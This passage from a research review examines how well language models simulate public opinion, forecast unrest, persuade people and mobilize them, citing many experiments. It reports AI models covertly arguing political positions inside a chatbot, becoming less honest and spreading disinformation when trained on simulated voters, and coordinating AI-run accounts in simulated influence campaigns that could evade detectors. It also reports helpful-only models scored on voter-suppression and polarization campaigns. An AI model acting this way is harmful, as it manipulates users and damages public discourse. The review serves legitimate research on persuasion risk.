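respondents. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, a poll of 100 people is typically off by about five percentage points. A model worth 49 people would typically be off by about seven points, and one worth seven people by more than 18.

| Source of the estimate | Questions | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|---|
| An equal share for every answer | Older surveys | 4 |
| Another population's answer to the same question | Older surveys | 10 |
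| The 16 language models | Older surveys | 6 to 23 |
| The 16 language models | Polls taken after the models' training | 7 to 49 |
| The same question, usually asked about two weeks earlier | Repeated US poll questions | 286 |

A model is therefore a cheap substitute for a very small poll. An organizer with no other data would learn something from it, but a recent survey on the subject is more reliable. Bang and colleagues also found that the best model did much worse than its average in surveys of populations that write less online, including those in Africa and Latin America, where it was only as accurate as a poll of 13 to 17 people.

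For latent grievances, the models' largest errors matter more than the average. The best model's worst tenth of questions accounted for half of its squared error, and asking other models did not reveal which questions those were. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second-best was off in the same direction 93% of the time. All 16 models together were worth 25 people, against 23 for the best one alone. Bang and colleagues suggest that the models draw on much the same public record and miss the same things. A complaint that journalists and commentators have overlooked may well be one of the things they miss.

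For subgroups such as young voters, the best model's estimates were as informative as surveying 27 members of the group when it worked alone, and 163 when it was given the poll's overall result on the same question. Conventional statistical software with the same survey data but no language model matched a survey of only 22, so the model contributed a lot. A language model therefore helps a party that already pays for polls more than it helps a few bus riders with a chatbot.

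### Which people and questions models get wrong

Models simulate groups least reliably when the groups are defined by religion or politics. In *SimBench*, scores fell by about ten points when models answered as people with a given level of religious practice and by five for a given political leaning, but by only about one for men or women. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that three models were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats on a question about vaccines. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes a simulator, tuned on a small pilot survey, that scored 0.85 overall on one measure of fit but 0.40 for conservatives. The lower figure is uncertain because it is based on only 215 conservatives. Similar errors are likely when models are used to profile voters, as in the Malaysian case described in a later section.

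Models also tend to give opinions where people have none. On the vaccine question, 26% of real respondents chose the neutral answer, but the models avoided it. Earlier research found that many people who choose such an answer have no view and would rather not admit it. This is a serious fault in a search for grievances, because simulated responses may show anger about something the real public has never thought about.

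Simulated survey respondents can match the average of real people's answers without matching their spread. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) found that their simulated residents of Baltimore agreed with one another too much. The variance of the answers, a measure of their spread, averaged 0.06, compared with the real figure of 0.10. That could matter a great deal in a case like Granovetter's bell-curve crowd, where the spread of thresholds decided the size of the riot. A simulation that makes everyone moderately annoyed would miss the few people angry enough to act first.

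New questions are a harder test for models than familiar ones. In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Morris, Leff and Enns compared simulated answers with those of 1,500 American adults. They concluded that models can approximate answers to the most common poll questions but fail on most new ones, and that moving to GPT-5 did not reliably help. Their employer sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Bang and colleagues found that stronger models did better on polls taken after the models were trained. But those polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, and most dealt with politics around a US election, a subject that training data covers heavily.

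### Forecasting unrest

Protest forecasting comes closer to the problem of inferring what people have not yet said, because a forecast concerns something that hasn't happened. It also predates modern language models. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (2014) describes a system that began forecasting civil unrest in ten Latin American countries in November 2012. It ran around the clock on tweets, news, blogs and economic data, and MITRE, an American research organization, independently scored its forecasts. EMBERS beat forecasts based only on how often unrest usually occurs, and it predicted the rise and fall of incidents during Brazil's protests of June 2013. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) discusses both the system's successes and the events it missed.

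Comparing a forecast's accuracy with the usual rate of unrest is essential. In a capital where people protest on 300 days a year, someone who predicts a protest every day will be right 82% of the time without knowing anything about people's grievances.

Even a forecast that beats the usual rate may not identify a latent grievance. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026), a paper on forecasting roadblocks in Bolivia, summarizes two older approaches. One used cascades of activity on Twitter to predict protests. By the time a cascade begins, people have voiced their complaint and may be organizing around it, so the approach forecasts when they will protest. In the other, Hlatshwayo and Redl used hundreds of social and economic indicators to predict unrest a year ahead. The most reliable predictors were past unrest, food price inflation and how many people had mobile phones. An organizer could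 use these to decide which country to watch, but not to find out which demand would bring people into the streets.

Language models could fill part of that gap because they can read local news and describe what people are upset about. The Bolivian study describes using statistical models for the regular patterns and language processing for what those models leave unexplained. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) compares forecasts of violent conflict based on what a model learned in training with forecasts made after the model has also retrieved outside information. The distinction matters because the model may have already learned the outcome in training.

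### When the model already knows the answer

When information about an outcome reaches a model before its test, which researchers call *leakage*, the model can appear to predict what it is only recalling. For example, Brazil's protests of June 2013 began over a rise in bus fares. If a researcher gives a current model Brazilian tweets from that April and asks which complaint will set off mass protests, the model may answer "bus fares" because it inferred this from the tweets, or because its training data includes a decade of articles about the protests.

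Bang and colleagues found a probable case of a model having seen survey results in training. Claude Fable 5.2 was as informative as 345 respondents on old questions from the General Social Survey, whose results appear in many articles and textbooks. On the other six survey programs, it was as informative as between 13 and 79 respondents. Removing names and dates from old text may not solve the problem, because a model can recognize a famous event from its details. A model with web search might also find the answer online.

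Researchers can also introduce leakage by using hindsight to choose test cases. If they test a model only on places where a movement later formed, it could do well by predicting a movement everywhere. A fair test has to include towns where people complained, about the bus service for example, and no movement followed.

The cleanest way to ensure that a model has not already read the answers is to record its predictions before anyone gives them. Bafna and colleagues did this with the Baltimore Area Survey, building a simulated counterpart for each of 1,271 people who had taken part in 2025 from that person's background and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that were new for 2026, and the researchers registered its predictions on July 8, before the survey began.

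The model did fairly well at ranking the questions by their average answer, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Two simple statistical methods based on the 2025 answers reached only about 0.2. The model was even better at predicting which questions would divide city residents from people in the surrounding county (0.88), and it did reasonably well for Black and White residents (0.68). It almost completely failed to rank the questions by how far conservatives and liberals would differ (0.08). But most of the questions were about everyday local matters on which those two groups barely disagree, so even two random halves of the real sample matched poorly on this measure (0.35).

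One of its errors was to overestimate how hard residents thought it would be to find a home equivalent to their own. Simulated residents rated this between "somewhat" and "very" difficult, while real residents rated it between "a little" and "somewhat" difficult. An organizer who relied on the simulation would have expected more anxiety about housing than the city had. The model probably predicted this complaint because it was plausible.

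### What a direct test would need

Seeing answers to some survey questions can help a model predict answers to related ones. When Bang and colleagues showed models some results from a survey and asked about the rest, accuracy rose most for questions from the same series, such as ratings of several politicians. But four strong models also improved by 28% to 41% on questions without such a closely related question. An organizer might use this to infer unvoiced complaints from those people have voiced. For example, if a poll showed that shift workers spend more on taxis and see less of their friends, a model might guess that they would support an evening bus, even if nobody had asked them.

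Predicting how opinions will change seems harder than predicting what they are. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) had models predict Americans' answers in 2019 from the same people's survey answers going back to 1986. Larger models were clearly better at simulating current opinion in well-documented populations, but accuracy at forecasting later answers improved much more slowly with size. The study's largest models had 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models.

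None of these studies asked a model to name a complaint that people held but had not voiced, and then checked whether the model was right. The Baltimore study comes closest. GPT-4.1 could predict how people felt about the businesses in their neighborhood, but the survey designers had already chosen to ask about them. Finding a latent grievance mostly means choosing what to ask about, and a direct test would leave that choice to the model. A later section proposes a backtest of this kind, which would have to use old text without revealing the outcome to the model.

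Surveys are also an imperfect check where people are afraid to speak openly. If residents hide a grievance from their neighbors, many will hide it from a pollster too, and a model that correctly inferred it would appear to be wrong. Researchers might then be unable to confirm the inference until a secret ballot or a protest.

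## Experiments on persuading people and getting them to act

An organizer who correctly guesses that a town resents losing its evening bus still has to win over doubters and get people to sign, donate or turn up. To test whether a model can help with this, researchers randomly assign some people to talk with a model that argues for a cause and others to chat about a neutral topic such as recycling, then compare the two groups. Most of these experiments measure opinions. A few measure a single act, such as signing a petition, which is closer to mobilization but still far from keeping people organized.

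### Changing opinions

One of the largest studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, late 2025), in which 19 language models argued with adults in the UK over 707 political positions. The study collected 76,977 responses. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a model for about nine minutes. Compared with a control group, the average conversation moved people 9.4 points toward the model's side. A conversation with GPT-4o moved them about three points more than a 200-word message from the same model.

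Opinions of well-known politicians moved less. In a *Nature* experiment by Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the experiment, reports that support for the model's candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale, more than a typical political advertisement achieves. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports larger shifts in Canada and Poland, and double-digit shifts on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs.

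One likely reason for the difference is that Americans had already heard almost everything there was to say about Trump. If so, a model may be more persuasive on subjects nobody has campaigned on, which include most latent grievances.

### What made the models persuasive

Facts, or claims that sounded like facts, were the most persuasive. Models in the *Science* study shifted people's views by 10.6 points when their instructions stressed facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 points when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to use moral appeals suited to the listener, or to listen sympathetically as some canvassers do, were less persuasive than those told only to be persuasive. Across the study, each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

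Hackenburg and colleagues found that bigger models were more persuasive, but estimated that ten times as much computing power added only 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. A small open model became about as persuasive as the older version when a second model picked the most promising of a dozen or more candidate replies. Developers without the largest computers can therefore also build persuasive AI.

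Across the study, the researchers' checks rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but accuracy fell when they told the newer GPT-4o to use facts. It then made more than 25 claims per conversation, and only 62% were accurate, against 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, but about 30% of its claims were inaccurate. The inaccurate claims do not seem to explain the persuasion, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that in Lin and colleagues' experiments, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

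This matters more for a campaign than for a survey. Nobody in the experiments rebutted the claims with better information, but a bus company would. If a riders' association gave the council 25 claims and ten were wrong, the company would need to expose only two or three of them to discredit the association.

### Models against experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as language models. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants in the UK exchanged messages with either a model or a person, without being told which. The models moved opinions by about 13 points compared with a neutral chat. Ordinary online workers moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters, who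 included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and had three weeks' notice. After eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practice against the AI, they moved opinions by 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

The models won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to the debaters' speed and length, the models did only as well as the coached debaters. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. Whether they felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

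The result is strong evidence about text chat between strangers, but weaker evidence about conversations on a doorstep or in a council meeting, where everyone talks at roughly the same speed. The experiments did not include speech or persuaders whom the participants already knew.

### Tailored messages

Tailoring messages to individuals has so far made them little more persuasive, despite a common fear that a model will work out each person's weak spot and write a message to suit. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 information about each participant and found its tailored messages persuasive, but not detectably more so than its generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over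 a generic one.

The much larger *Science* study did detect a benefit from tailoring, but it added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. The researchers tried several methods, some of which used participants' initial opinions, their written reasons for them and nine facts such as age and party. No method added more than a point. Tailoring can help only if different people respond to different arguments, and most people seem to respond to much the same ones.

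There may be exceptions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an earlier study in which messages about an immigration policy clearly worked only when they were targeted. All of these experiments also fixed the cause in advance and tailored the argument for it. An organizer can choose which complaint to raise with each person, such as taxi fares with a nurse, or how a daughter gets home from work with her father. This requires knowing people's grievances, and it could matter more than adjusting the wording.

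### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all the experiments so far, the researchers made sure a political conversation took place. Velez and colleagues studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it introduces political arguments. They built a chatbot, recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of that group also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

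Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by one percentage point in the intended direction, with a margin of error (−1.6 to 3.7) that included zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just large enough to detect, but about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

The main obstacle was that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though Velez and colleagues had chosen the subject because it relates to jobs, money and AI. After five weeks, two thirds of the participants assigned to receive the covert argument had never seen it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% still never saw the argument.

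Even when the argument came up, it was weak. The sentences about basic income came to 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect as soon as it ended, whereas a covert remark might have been weeks old when its effect was measured. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times the average but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect, so fading explains only part of the gap.

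Participants who used the covert version were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

The experiment is a good test of whether an AI company could secretly steer its customers' politics by changing a chatbot's instructions. But it poorly represents an AI swarm, whose fake accounts can go to forum threads where people are already arguing about money instead of waiting for someone to mention it.

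### Why reach matters

The effect of a campaign on average opinion is the share of people it reaches multiplied by how far it moves each of them. If 2% of a population had the open conversation about basic income and everyone else was unaffected, support would change by

*0.02 × 21 = 0.42*

or about 0.4 percentage points. To match the single point that the covert chatbot achieved among its users, nearly 5% of the population would need to have the open conversation.

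Making the model more persuasive increases its effect proportionally, but there is limited room to do so. In the experiments on policy opinions, ordinary online workers moved people by about five points, and the best combination of AI methods moved them by an estimated 16, roughly three times as much. Reach varies far more, since one message may get to 50 people and another to 5 million. Ben Tappin makes this argument in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, and the experiments support it.

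Few people seek out such conversations. In the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cost of persuading voters with chatbots. In two experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements or a video of a teacher. Including the cost of getting voters to engage, a chatbot cost an estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand, because campaigns can buy more television time, while it is less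 clear where they would find many more people who want to argue with a chatbot.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. This probably makes it easier to persuade people who are already in the conversation, but it doesn't help bring them into it.

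### Paid volunteers and strangers online

The reach calculation assumes that the 2% would respond like the people in the experiment, which is doubtful. Participants in the UK studies came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and earned about £12 an hour. They had agreed to a conversation before they knew what it would be about. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a writing or attention check, and typically fewer than 5% of the rest dropped out after being assigned to a group. Someone who gets a message about buses from an unknown account can ignore it, block the sender or leave after one line.

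Strangers also have reasons for suspicion that study participants lack. Participants know that a university or similar body is responsible for the study, even if they don't know whether they are talking to a machine. On social media, the same message might come from a scammer. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that most research forces people to see the messages and doesn't examine whether they consider this kind of outreach legitimate.

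Some evidence points the other way. Participants in the *Science* study could stop after two exchanges and still receive their fixed payment, but they averaged seven, which suggests that many enjoyed the conversation. In one of Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a chatbot that said it was an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. Testing people who have not agreed to take part would provide stronger evidence, but it raises serious ethical problems, as the University of Zurich's secret experiment on Reddit showed.

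### Signatures and donations

Organizers try to change people's opinions in order to get them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could get people to sign real petitions from groups such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, Liberty and the Woodland Trust. Participants talked for about seven minutes with either a model that tried to get them to sign or one that discussed a neutral subject. They counted as having signed only if they went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organization.

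In the first experiment, with 8,000 people, the conversation raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, with 9,950 people, newer models and different instructions, it raised the share by 19.7 points. The conversation had less effect on more demanding acts. In the first experiment, participants gave an extra £0.08 of their study bonus to the organization. They also made about two more clicks in a tedious task that raised money for it, but this effect was no longer clear when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

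The most useful finding about latent grievances is that changing minds and getting people to act seem to be separate skills. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight sets of instructions in the second. The ones that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue changed opinions most but raised signatures least, though still by 16.2 points. Letting the model choose among several methods raised signatures most, by 23.7 points. With so few combinations, the experiments could have missed a modest link between the two effects.

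Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. People with a latent grievance already agree but have not acted, so the petition results are more relevant to them than the larger literature on opinion. These results suggest that a model could be quite good at getting such people to take a first small step, provided that someone has already found the grievance and written the petition.

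In the last of the experiments on expert persuaders, Claude Opus 4.6 increased charitable donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. The 2,888 participants talked with Claude, with one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, or with a model on a neutral subject. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, for which the firm had raised more than £820,000 between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more on average.

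The canvassers typed their messages, which may not be what they do best. They could not paste in prepared text or start a reply while waiting for the other person's message. When the researchers studied opinions, slowing the models down removed their advantage over the debaters. The donation experiment did not include a slowed-down model, so it is unclear whether speed also explains this result.

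The stakes were also tiny, and the money was a bonus that participants had only just been promised. Giving away 50 pence of that bonus is easier than giving away 50 pence of one's own money, and much easier than giving up an evening.

### From one act to lasting participation

A movement needs people who stay involved for months. The follow-up surveys give some idea of how much of a single conversation's effect lasts that long.

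| Experiment | Outcome | Soon after the conversation | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* | Opinion on UK policies after talking with GPT-4o | About 9 points | 36% to 42% of the effect left after one month |
| Lin and colleagues in *Nature* | Support for a US presidential candidate | 2 to 3 points | About a third of the effect left after one month |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Opinion on benefits for undocumented immigrants, on a five-point scale | 0.36 | 0.21 after five weeks |
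| Hackenburg and colleagues on expert persuaders | Opinion on UK policies | AI 12.9 points, people 7.3 | AI 1.9 points, people 0.4, after five to ten months |
| The same study | Share of a £1 bonus donated | AI 21.3 points, canvassers 6.6 | No detectable effect of either on a new donation after about 4.5 months |

A 15-minute chat still had some effect ten months later, which is impressive. But if the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded as much as those in the fourth row, the 0.42-point change from reaching 2% of a population would shrink to about 0.06 points. An organizer would then have to keep talking to people, and Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to study the effect of repeated conversations.

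The donation row is the most discouraging for anyone who wants to build a movement, because the people Claude got to give once did not become regular supporters. When the researchers offered them another £1 a few months later, they gave about as much as people who had never discussed the charity.

Even a lasting habit of donating would not make someone a member of a new movement. Save the Children already had a trusted name, staff to spend the money and a well-understood purpose. The petitions also came from established organizations, which had already identified the problem, decided whom to blame and written the demand. The models in these experiments only had to get people to act. Riders who have just lost their bus service have no such organization, so somebody would have to build one before they could join it.

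Movements have an advantage over election campaigns because they can succeed without changing average opinion. Suppose a model reached 20,000 people, or 2% of the adults in a city with a million adults, and raised the share who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points, as in the second petition experiment. That would add about 3,900 signatures. A change of that size would have little effect on most elections, but a city council would notice the petition. If even 1% of the extra signers helped run the campaign, it would have 39 new organizers. The experiments give no reason to choose 1% over 10% or zero, because they did not measure whether signers later joined an organization.

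The signers would lack the ties to one another that McAdam's volunteers had, because each would have talked only to a model. Hackenburg and colleagues note that relationships can also make text messages unusually effective, citing a study of voters who texted their friends before the 2018 US midterm elections. A model could draft those texts or suggest whom to contact, but their effect would still depend on friendships that predate the campaign.

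## Tests on simulated social networks

Running a campaign takes weeks of decisions, each depending on how the public and the opponents reacted to the last. An experiment with one conversation can't show whether a model is good at this, and testing it on a real town would mean deceiving the residents. Researchers have therefore built simulated social networks and let language models run campaigns on them.

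The software for such a test works like a small social media site, with accounts, followers and a feed that determines which posts each account sees. Language models run the accounts. Most play ordinary users, each with a short personal description, such as a retired teacher who follows local news, and the rest have a campaign goal. In each round the models read their feeds and choose whether to post, reply, share or do nothing. The software then updates the feeds for the next round.

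Researchers can score the simulated public, for example by counting the accounts that adopt a slogan or by tracking a number that represents each account's opinion. They can also score the campaign by checking which of its tasks the model completed. A high score on either measure shows that a model can keep a campaign going in the simulation. How well these scores predict a campaign's effect on real people depends on how closely the simulated public resembles a real one, which researchers have rarely checked.

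### Ten accounts with one goal

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much information a group of AI-run accounts needs to work as a team. Llama 3.3, a Meta model that anyone can download, ran all 50 accounts in the network. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they were given at first. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of the 40 leaned toward the campaign's side and half against it.

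In the simplest condition, each operator knew the goal but not which other accounts shared it. In the next, the operators also had a list of their teammates. In the most organized condition, they had the list and also met in a private channel every five rounds to review how their posts had performed and propose strategies. A separate model then condensed the proposals into five strategies. Orlando and colleagues ran each condition three times, for 50 rounds each time.

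| Measure | Goal only | Goal and list of teammates | List and regular meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operators' comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Similarity of operators' posts, from 0 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

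Most of the increase in coordination came from giving the operators a list of their teammates. Ten accounts can form 90 one-way links by commenting on or re-sharing one another's posts. The operators formed about 67 of these when they knew only the goal and about 80 once they had the list, and the meetings added no more. Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing who is on the team can produce almost as much coordination as planning together. If so, a swarm could operate without a central command for investigators to find.

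According to the paper's main text, no operator received guidelines on how to coordinate, but the appendix says the second condition added "explicit instructions for coordination" to the list of names. Some of the teamwork may therefore have come from following instructions. The goal-only condition is better evidence that coordination can arise by itself, since operators who didn't know who their teammates were still gave them 82% of their re-shares.

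The effect on ordinary users was smaller and less certain. They re-shared the organized operators' posts more often, but they did not comment more, and the operators' audience was no more varied than before. The share of original posts with the hashtag rose from 42% in the first condition to 54% in the last, but those figures include the operators' own posts, and the goal-only runs differed from one another by more than that increase. More than 80% of users who already leaned toward the campaign adopted the hashtag after seeing ten or fewer operator posts, while opponents took longer. Orlando and colleagues note that using a hashtag does not necessarily mean agreeing with it.

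Investigators may be able to spot a group of accounts that never repeats a sentence, because its members keep making the same point. A model can reword its posts to avoid the copying that gave away the campaigns Schoch and colleagues studied. But the similarity score in the table compares meanings, so rewording alone does not lower it. The operators scored about 0.9, and ordinary users about 0.62. An operator who noticed this could tell the accounts to vary their arguments, which the study did not test.

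### Opinion with and without a campaign

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger simulation that follows a campaign from its first study of the audience to its final evaluation. Schroeder, Cha and Kunst worked on both this study and the *Science* article about malicious swarms. Simulated civilians make up the public, and operators post on behalf of the campaign. A manager reads progress reports and sends the operators private guidance, but never posts. The main runs had 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators, all played by Google's Gemma 4, another downloadable model.

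Each civilian's opinion on a subject is a number from 0 to 10. These numbers drift even when nobody is campaigning, because civilians read one another's posts. To separate the drift from the campaign, Olejnik and colleagues gave every campaign run a matching run with the same civilians and the same platform but no operators or manager. They then calculated what they call *lift*:

*lift = change with the campaign − change without it*

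If a campaign aims to lower a number, they reverse the sign so that positive lift always means success. Suppose average support for an evening bus rises from 6.0 to 6.5 in a run with a campaign, and from 6.0 to 6.3 in the matching run without one. The lift is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Someone who saw only the first run would credit the campaign with the full 0.5, more than twice its real effect. Investigators of real campaigns nearly always face this problem, because they can't observe the same public without the campaign.

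One simulated campaign aimed to raise trust in a foreign country and support for an unfamiliar food. Over 13 pairs of runs, its average lift was 0.130 for trust and 0.132 for support. Another campaign, meant to lower trust in public institutions, achieved a lift of 0.336. All three results were far too consistent to be due to chance. Olejnik and colleagues also ran one larger simulation, with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, but only to show that the software works at that size.

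The consistency is easy to misread. It shows that the simulator reliably gives this answer, and the answer depends on a rule that the researchers wrote. When a civilian comes across a post, Gemma judges whether it is relevant, which way it argues and how persuasive it is. The software then works out how far the civilian's opinion moves:

*movement = persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition discount × update rate × direction × the judge's confidence*

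Suppose a post has a persuasiveness of 0.6, the civilian trusts its source at 0.5, the judge's confidence is 0.8 and the update rate is 0.1. If the personal weight and the repetition discount are both 1, the civilian moves by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.024 points. Doubling the update rate to 0.2 would double the movement. Because the researchers chose the rate before the run, a lift of 0.336 can't be meaningfully compared with the roughly nine points that real people moved in the *Science* experiment on persuasion. Olejnik and colleagues write that their results do not estimate persuasion in the real world.

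The simulator is more useful for seeing where a campaign's effect came from. Both campaigns reached about half of the civilians. In the campaign against public institutions, 90% of the measured encounters with posts changed a civilian's opinion, compared with roughly a third in the other campaign. The campaigns differed in subject, direction and number of aims, so it is unclear which difference mattered, but researchers could vary one at a time to find out.

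In the campaign against institutions, the civilians' views also ended up more widely spread, measuring 4.71 against 3.87 in the runs without a campaign. This would matter to an organizer because, as in Granovetter's crowds, the spread can matter more than the average. A campaign that barely moves average opinion but pushes some people to an extreme might therefore produce more action than you'd expect from its lift. IO Factory can't test this because its civilians have opinions and accounts but nothing to protest against.

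The researchers chose in advance which opinion to move and in which direction. The operators studied the simulated population before posting anything, but Gemma only had to work out how to argue for the chosen change, not search for grievances.

### Practicing on simulated voters

Researchers can also use simulated publics to train models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, write campaign statements based on the biographies of real candidates for the US Congress. Each model wrote two statements per candidate, and 20 simulated voters, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning statement. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the reasons the voters gave.

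El and Zou then tested the trained models against their untrained versions on 1,024 new candidates. After the second kind of training, Llama's statements won 54.9% of the votes and Qwen's won 53.0%, where 50% would be a tie.

The training also made the models less honest, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. A checking model found disinformation in 6.4% of the trained Llama's statements, up from 5.1%, and populist rhetoric in 25.0%, up from 23.0%. The paper's abstract makes the tradeoff look worse by pairing Llama's gain of 4.9 points with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism. Qwen gained only 2.4 points in the version of the training that produced those increases. Both increases are also relative, so the 22.3% is a rise from 5.7% of statements to 7.0%.

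When the models wrote social media posts about news stories, the same training almost tripled Qwen's rate of disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8%, but cut Llama's from 7.8% to 5.5%.

The models also learned to assign blame, which is more relevant to movements. In one of El and Zou's examples, the untrained model presented a candidate as a defender of the Constitution but did not say who was attacking it. After training, the model's statement accused the "radical progressive left" of an assault on the Constitution. The model learned to name a culprit without being told to, because the simulated voters preferred statements that named one. Deciding whom to blame is a large part of framing, so a model may be able to learn some of this skill from practice alone.

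El and Zou tested only product descriptions on people, so it is unknown whether the trained Llama learned what real voters want. In 925 comparisons, people preferred its description 56.2% of the time, and the simulated customers had preferred it 55.9% of the time. This close match is the best evidence in any of these studies that a simulated audience can stand in for a real one, but it comes from about the easiest possible case. People said which of two descriptions of an electronic product would make them more likely to buy it, and they had no reason to be loyal to either. A real voter has a party, a memory of the last election and the option of staying home, which the simulated voters did not have.

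### Anthropic's influence-campaign test

In April 2026, Anthropic added a test to its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The model has to run a covert campaign on several imitation social media platforms for several simulated weeks, adapting when the platforms interfere, for example by banning accounts. The test scores the campaign rather than the public. Anthropic runs it on a *helpful-only model*, a version with little or no training to refuse harmful requests, to learn what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

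In one scenario, the model tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. In the other, it tries to deepen divisions between social groups.

*Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an outside summary, describes the original version of the test, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Mythos Preview. That model reportedly met 59.5% of the criteria in the voter-suppression scenario and 42.1% in the polarization scenario, and still needed a lot of human direction. Anthropic changed the method in July, so these percentages can't be compared with the later scores, which are out of 32. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives scores for four models on the new version. Each score is the median of eight attempts at the hardest of three levels.

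| Helpful-only version of | Released | Voter suppression | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

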